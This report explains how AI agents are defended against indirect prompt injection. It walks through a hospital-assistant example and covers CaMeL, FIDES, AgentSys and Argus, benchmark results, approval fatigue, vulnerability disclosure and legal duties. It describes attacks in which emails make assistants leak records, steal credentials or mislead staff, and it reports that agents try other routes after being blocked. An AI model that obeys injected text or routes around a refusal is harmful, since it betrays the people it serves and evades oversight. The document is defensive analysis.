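Guards and the security manager may read the badge records, but the search also used details from the email. Only guards may read both, so only they may read the result. Because the contractor isn't a guard, the interpreter blocks the reply.

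The attacker chose which door the assistant looked up, and the isolated model may have accepted the claim about the security manager. As a last check, the assistant can still show the draft to the guard, who may well question why a lock contractor wants to know about the pharmacy.

This works only if the hospital applies the permitted-flow rule to every outgoing message. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a looser policy, under which a message has to satisfy only one of the two rules. The policy treats a disclosure as intentional if the user's request alone led to it. It would still block the reply if the assistant took the contractor's address from the email, because that address would be untrusted, but it would let the names go out if the assistant took the address from the hospital's own directory.

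### Separate memories in AgentSys

In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often injections succeed when they stay longer in an undefended agent's context window. In tasks with four tool calls, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent with its own context window. The main agent must specify the fields to return, such as a name and an email address, before the tool runs. The worker reads the raw result and returns those fields, and the software discards the rest.

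A worker may need more tools to find the answer. If it requests a tool call that would change something, another model, which doesn't see the raw result, compares the call with the user's request. If that model refuses the call, the software removes passages that look like instructions and lets the worker try again, up to a fixed number of times.

AgentSys lets the main agent choose its next step after each answer, so it suits open-ended work better than a plan fixed in advance, but it offers a weaker guarantee. The software checks only that a worker's answer is in a valid format, so a field for a name can contain "Alice" followed by a command. The model that reviews workers' calls doesn't review the main agent's, so a command that reaches the main agent isn't checked again.

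### Limits in the operating system

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, a defence that runs in the Linux kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs have to go through it to open a file or connect to a network. Argus is designed to protect existing agents without changes to their code.

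Argus derives a list of files, operations and network addresses that the user's typed request permits. Nothing the agent reads later can add to the list. Argus pauses the agent's attempts to send data, to change files outside the working folder, or to delete files that existed before the session. It lets an attempt through if the list or the administrator's settings cover it. Otherwise, it uses a separate language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to check whether the attempt fits the request.

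Argus also tracks secrets. Once a program has opened a file of passwords, that program and any others that receive data from it lose automatic access to addresses the user didn't name, even ones the administrator approved. When it rejects an attempt, it stops only the program responsible, and the agent can look for another way to do the job.

Clever wording can't stop the kernel from pausing an attempted action. But a language model decides the unclear cases, so Argus can't provide the same guarantees as a policy written entirely in code. Argus also evaluates network traffic by destination. The hospital's assistant might contact the same server to unlock the pharmacy and to check that it is locked, and Argus would have trouble distinguishing the two requests. It is better suited to coding agents, which do most of their work through files and commands.

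### Test results

The table gives results without each design and then with it. AgentDojo simulates office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, in which agents run real commands on a computer. The CaMeL results come from reruns by the designers of rival defences.

| Design and testers | Tests and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
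| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL, Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| AgentSys, Wen and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| CaMeL, Kashyap and colleagues | ORBIT, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% |
| Argus, Kashyap and colleagues | ORBIT, GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 98.4% → 98.2% |

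(The completion rates for FIDES are simple averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Meta's announcement reports no tests of the Rule of Two.)

Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, so FIDES was almost certain to pass the security test. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an operator won't have a list of the fields an attacker will use. Most of the tasks FIDES failed were ones it was supposed to block, such as reading a bill and making the payment it specified. Under the same rules, an ordinary agent that couldn't hide untrusted text completed about 8 percentage points fewer tasks than FIDES. The gap was 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, and the designers expect better models to narrow the remaining loss in completed tasks.

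Testers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports a comparatively modest loss, but in Wen and colleagues' rerun, CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. The choice of model probably explains much of this difference, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program and GPT-4o mini is a small model. With GPT-5.1, the loss was about 21 points. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, and in the AgentDojo rerun CaMeL used about seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

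The 45.2% attack success rate for CaMeL on ORBIT is harder to explain. ORBIT counts an attack as successful if it works in any of five runs, which raises every reported rate. In 15 of the 126 attack scenarios, the malicious instruction is in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design, but those could account for at most 15 of the 57 successes. The others may be due to shell commands, since a single command can do many things and a policy for "run a command" can do little to restrict them.

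Argus's results varied with the model and the attack. It cut the attack success rate from 8.1% to zero with Claude Opus 4.7, from 55.9% to 27.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 56.8% to 36.9% with GLM-5.2. With GLM-5.2, it also raised alarms in 28% of harmless runs. With GPT-5.1, it stopped every attack designed to make the model run planted commands, but 80% of attacks planted in search results still worked because the resulting web requests looked like ordinary ones.

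AgentSys resisted adaptive attacks fairly well. A program that repeatedly rewrote the injections raised the attacks' overall success rate to 2.1%, though the rate reached 6.9% in the banking tasks. Without the separate contexts, but with the other protections, even the standard attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its attacks knowing only which attempts had succeeded. On GPT-4o mini, five of the defences had nearly stopped the fixed attacks, but the revised attacks got past all of these except Progent's policy checks. Attacks also worked much better when the user left the choice of action open, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever an email said. A system with labels has to block such a request or ask a person.

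### Human approval

Approval requests are only useful if people read them. The testers refused only 13.6% of Anthropic's planted commands, and they got worse as they went on. According to the website Hyrax, they blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, adding human review to the classifier would have cut the share of missed commands only from 11% to about 9.5%.

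Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe. The planted commands are better evidence of it, but Anthropic had a product decision to defend, and paid testers may care less about a computer than its owner does. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans. People may read plans more carefully than commands, or plans may need correcting more often.

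Many approval requests give the person too little information to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed approval designs and found that most requests in working products show a raw command on a single line. Some products only ask whether to allow the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the request was uninformative, and some cases involved both. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

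Even careful users have reasons to approve an agent's requests without close review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, suggests that those who watch an agent's output as it works review its requests less closely. Setting permissions in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set earlier may not suit a later situation. Similarly, a guard who allows a door to be unlocked during delivery hours may not have considered days with no deliveries.

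Asking for approval less often is more promising. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. The assistant could open tickets by itself, but would have to ask the guard before unlocking the loading bay and could never unlock the pharmacy. The pharmacy ban doesn't depend on the guard being alert.

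Labels can also reduce the number of approval requests, because the system has to ask only when a call fails the rules. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier tests treated such systems unfairly by counting every blocked call as a failure, while the unprotected agents used for comparison had, in effect, automatic approval for every action. In their tests on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Their design, Prudentia, gives the planner the rules in advance so that it can avoid breaking them. It completed 59% of tasks without any approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the agent that always asked.

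Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of outside text. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but a user who misses a hidden eleventh task approves that too. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would catch malicious actions, and left the design of the approval screen to later work. They suggest showing where the data came from and how the system has labelled it. In the pharmacy case, a useful approval request would show that the reply lists four members of staff and that the contractor is not allowed to read badge records.

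### What still gets through

The assistant can still give the guard a false answer. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make FIDES's isolated model return an empty summary. An operator could require both a message's content and the decision to send it to be trusted, but then the agent could never forward a summary of outside mail. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless by default, though Costa and colleagues say an operator can check them too. The hospital should at least mark any answer that draws on outside text, since a guard may act on it.

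An attacker can also corrupt an action the user requested, as in the refund tests. Kashyap and colleagues exclude harm done entirely through permitted operations, such as writing false content in a file the user asked the agent to edit. At the hospital, a contractor's email might not be able to make the assistant open a ticket, but it could still supply the wrong door number for a ticket the user requested.

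Chu points out that individually permitted actions can do harm in combination. Agents make this more likely because they tend to look for another route after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?*. If the hospital checks who will read the information only when the assistant sends email, the assistant might put the four names in a maintenance ticket instead, so the rule has to cover every channel the assistant can use to share information.

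Labels follow data, but people can also learn from what an agent does. If the assistant opens a ticket only when somebody has used the loading bay at night, the maintenance firm can infer from a ticket that somebody was there. Costa and colleagues accept this leak. They argue that preventing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the agent has read something confidential. Web browsers make the same compromise.

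Finally, the software will enforce a mistaken policy as strictly as a sound one. Kolluri and colleagues promise protection only when the labels and policies are correct and the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. If someone at the hospital lists contractors as permitted readers of badge records, the reply about the pharmacy goes out and no check fails. After every change to the labels, the hospital could look for such errors by creating a badge record for an invented employee and emailing the assistant from an outside account to ask for it.

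## Duties of vendors and operators

The hospital can test its own labels and settings, but only the vendor can repair the product. When a researcher reports a way to manipulate an assistant, the vendor decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, and that decision often determines whether customers hear about the problem.

### What counts as a vulnerability

CVE identifiers, the public names for vulnerabilities, come from a voluntary programme and don't oblige anyone to fix the flaws they name. Many of the organisations that assign them are software suppliers naming flaws in their own products. The supplier normally gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw gets an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the supplier refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide.

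The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A supplier can't refuse to assign a CVE identifier solely because the product uses AI, and it should assign one in unclear cases.

Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection method usually doesn't count as a vulnerability. In EchoLeak, an email that got past Microsoft's injection classifier would probably not have qualified by itself, but the software's failure to remove one form of external link would have. Unsafe default settings usually count too, unless they are widely known and well documented. If the hospital's assistant had shipped with door unlocking set to "always allow", that could have been a vulnerability in the product, but it wasn't one here because the installer chose the setting.

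Vendors should also disclose a flaw if other people need to act on it or assess their own risk. By that rule, Microsoft should probably have issued a CVE identifier for the gap in Copilot's audit logs.

The CVE Program's AI working group has drafted guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE identifiers. According to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications, not in the models they use. NVIDIA takes the same position in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. This fits most of the leaks described earlier, which the vendor fixed by closing a channel in ordinary software without changing the model.

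### Scores for faults that work only sometimes

An identifier shows that a flaw exists but not whether to fix it first, as Ray Carney of Tenable told a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026). To set priorities, many organisations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. *From Description to Score* (2025) counts 40,009 CVEs published in 2024, over 38% more than the year before.

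Part of the score measures how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. In version 3.1, the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.

Attack vector (AV) is 0.85 for an attack over the internet. Attack complexity (AC) is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. Privileges required (PR) is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account and usually 0.62 if an ordinary account is enough. User interaction (UI) is 0.85 if the victim doesn't have to do anything and 0.62 otherwise.

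*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies this scoring method to attacks on a clinical AI system. Taking over a user's computer to inject instructions scores 3.89, the highest possible value. An attack by a malicious user with an ordinary account scores 2.84, and one with a stolen access key, which also depends on a user's action, scores 2.07. The scores are based on published flaws in other software, used as stand-ins, so they don't measure how often the model would follow injected instructions.

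The formula has no term for how often an injection works. A scorer could treat the model's unpredictability as high complexity, which would lower the top value from 3.89 to 2.22. But an injection that works half the time would then get the same score as one that works once in 1,000 attempts.

Scorers can also disagree about simpler questions, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something. If a flaw exposes data without altering or deleting it, deciding that the victim must act can lower the overall score from 7.5 to 6.5. The US vulnerability database and Microsoft gave SearchLeak those two scores, and the one click it required may explain the difference.

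Intermittent faults are hard to confirm and fix. Suppose an injection works half the time and the vendor attempts a fix. If the fix did nothing, five clean tests in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. For an injection that works 1% of the time, the vendor would need about 345 clean tests to be equally sure.

OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of third-party injection in its safety bounty programme only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works 10% of the time would fall below the threshold, yet someone who sent it to 50 inboxes would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

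OWASP is drafting a scoring system for AI that treats inconsistent flaws differently. AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* reports that version 0.8, published in March 2026, considers whether a flaw appears inconsistently, because that makes it harder to detect. The system also considers how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. Those two factors probably matter more at the hospital, where the same injection could create a false ticket or open the pharmacy.

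### Reports that vendors reject

Microsoft has published a severity scale that rates prompt injection by its result. An attack that steals another user's data is critical if it requires no action by that user, and important, one level lower, if it requires one or more clicks. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue. Extracting the system prompt is out of scope. The scale is a guideline, and Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical even though it required a click.

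Judging by results is sensible, but the scale underrates false answers. The intruder changed only the output of the hospital's assistant, making it blame the payroll office for failed sign-ins, but a guard left the loading bay unwatched as a result.

Microsoft rejected four reports about Copilot from the researcher John Russell, saying they did not meet its criteria. TecnetOne describes the argument that such behaviour is a limitation of the technology, which a vendor can't remove without making the product less useful. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs. That is good evidence that Microsoft could have blocked them, but it doesn't show that Claude would refuse every rewording.

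Anthropic has used the same defence for a design choice. In January 2026, the security company OX Security reported that the Model Context Protocol let applications start programs on a computer without checking the commands they passed. The report concerned ordinary commands more than injection. Anthropic called this "expected behavior" and updated its documentation, according to anim.hr (2026). OX Security wanted the protocol changed, and counted more than 7,000 affected servers that were publicly accessible. Anthropic left each developer to add the check, while changing the protocol would have protected even developers who never read the documentation.

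Some vendors accept a vulnerability report but don't disclose the flaw publicly. Aonan Guan used injected text to steal credentials through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. GitHub first called its case a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce. Anthropic rated the severity of its case 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. All three companies eventually paid Guan, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

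The case for a notice is strongest for these tools, because some users stay on older versions. Security scanners look for CVE identifiers, so they won't flag an old version whose vulnerability doesn't have one.

Vendors have practical reasons to be selective about vulnerability reports. Participants in the CVE Program's forum described receiving many duplicate, mistaken and AI-generated reports, and a vendor that treats every odd answer as a vulnerability will have less time for real ones. Vendors can reasonably demand evidence of harm for this reason, but it does not justify withholding news of harm they have confirmed.

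Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no established policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among policies that covered particular kinds of AI flaw, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, compared with 90% for model copying and 27% for jailbreaking. A researcher who finds a prompt injection flaw may have nowhere to report it if the vendor has no policy or its policy excludes such flaws.

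### Who is responsible for the hospital's assistant

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, deployers who offer agents to users, tool suppliers, the outside services that agents contact, and users. It argues that guidance for each party should match what that party controls.

| Weakness | Who can best fix it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model obeys a contractor's email | The model's maker can make this rarer | The product's seller can filter the email, and the hospital can limit the assistant's access |
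| The chat window loads outside images | The product's seller | The hospital can block outside sites |
| The badge connector returns another customer's records | The connector's supplier | The hospital can test for it and disconnect |
| One account can read every mailbox | The hospital | The seller can supply a narrower default |
| The maintenance firm trusts every ticket | The maintenance firm | The hospital can require a phone call in the contract |

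The first row is the easiest to neglect, because the model's maker, the seller and the hospital can each assume that another has dealt with it. The maker can't see which mailboxes the hospital has connected, and the hospital can't retrain the model. The seller is best placed to coordinate, since it chose the model and wrote the software around it. Its contract with the hospital could specify who investigates a suspected injection, who keeps the logs, and how soon the seller must report a flaw.

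The Forum's members benefit when others share the responsibility. The Forum is right that potential damage grows with the permissions a user has granted, but a guard at the hospital didn't choose the assistant's permissions and can't see most of them. The guard's duty is closer to reading approval requests carefully and reporting strange answers.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, protective measures must address poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to cover an email whose text changes what an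 AI assistant does.

This duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component.

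The hospital's assistant may not be high-risk, because Annex III has no entry for searching door records. Annex III does cover systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers, so if the hospital turned the assistant into a tool for checking nurses' punctuality, the hospital could become the system's legal provider under Article 25 and take on the provider's duties. That change would also raise the question of purpose limitation.

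Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already imposes a security duty on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and on any processor that handles the data for it. If the hospital is in the EU, it is the controller of its badge records and staff email, and the assistant's seller is probably a processor if it hosts the data. Both must take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the processing. The article's examples include encryption, the ability to restore data, and regular testing.

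The GDPR's requirement of "appropriate" security measures leaves room for argument. In a 2023 case about a breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak doesn't by itself prove that the measures were inadequate, but that the data controller has to prove they were appropriate. A hospital could defend itself after a kind of prompt injection that nobody had foreseen, but it would struggle to justify an AI system's account that could read every mailbox when the task needed only one.

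In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company acts deceptively if it misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions, such as how secure its product is. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC relied on this law in its complaint against Verkada, which led to the 20-year order.

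The FTC is now using the same law to investigate AI developers. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported the inquiry on 30 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, then reported that the FTC had formally demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC sent the demands on 14 October, and each is more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). They cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies, which would let the FTC compare the companies' promises with their conduct. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had also demanded testimony. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence, and they don't establish that either company broke the law.

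### OWASP's lists and official guidance

OWASP's lists are advisory, so ignoring them is not in itself illegal, but a customer can write them into a contract, and a regulator could use them as evidence of what competent companies do. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* includes cascading failures and goal hijacking. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) explains four other categories and suggests controls for them. The company sells products for this purpose, but most of the controls don't require them.

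| OWASP category | At the hospital | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | The assistant unlocks a door because an email asked it to | Authorise every high-impact action |
| Identity and privilege abuse | It uses a manager's credentials to answer a guard | Give users, agents and tools only the rights they need |
| Supply chain | It loads a connector that someone has tampered with | Keep an inventory and block untrusted sources |
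| Poisoned memory or context | It saves a false rule from an email | Check data before it enters memory |

According to TecnetOne, OWASP considers revealing a system prompt a risk if the prompt contains secrets or if the product relies on it to enforce security, but not a vulnerability in itself. At the hospital, revealing a prompt containing the rule "guards may not open the pharmacy" would be harmless if the door software also enforced it.

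The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) similarly asks developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, to track its components, and to monitor its behaviour. The National Cyber Security Centre's warning about "confusable deputies" is also advisory. In 2023 the centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and other agencies published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which places more of the burden on suppliers by asking them to reduce risks where they can and inform customers about the rest. By that standard, the three companies that paid Guan should have warned their users.

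The Frontier Model Forum considers general security standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still relevant to the systems around an agent. Federal agencies must follow some of these standards, including the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, but most private companies can choose whether to follow them. The Forum also warns that existing identity systems are designed for predictable software acting for a single person or machine. They are poorly suited to an agent that passes work to other agents, so a company could follow an older standard closely and still not know on whose behalf access was granted.

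### Whether any of this reduces incidents

There is little evidence on whether these measures reduce break-ins. Article 15 can't have prevented any yet, and the FTC's inquiries are only months old. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bounty programmes increased the number of vulnerabilities reported, often for less than the cost of finding them internally. Finding more flaws should help, but it doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins.

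Counts of published vulnerabilities do not show how many of them attackers use. Robert Hansen of the security company Rude Evidence told the CVE forum that published vulnerabilities were increasing much faster than those attackers use. Vendors also make the record less complete when they fix injection flaws without publishing an advisory.

Piao and colleagues also compared disclosure policies with 320 public incidents linked to AI vendors. Most incidents concerned harmful or false content, while the policies mainly addressed technical flaws. Vendors tended to clarify their rules after problems had appeared. The comparison can't show whether a better policy would have prevented an incident. To find that out, researchers would need to follow similar organisations that adopted a control at different times and count confirmed leaks the same way at each.
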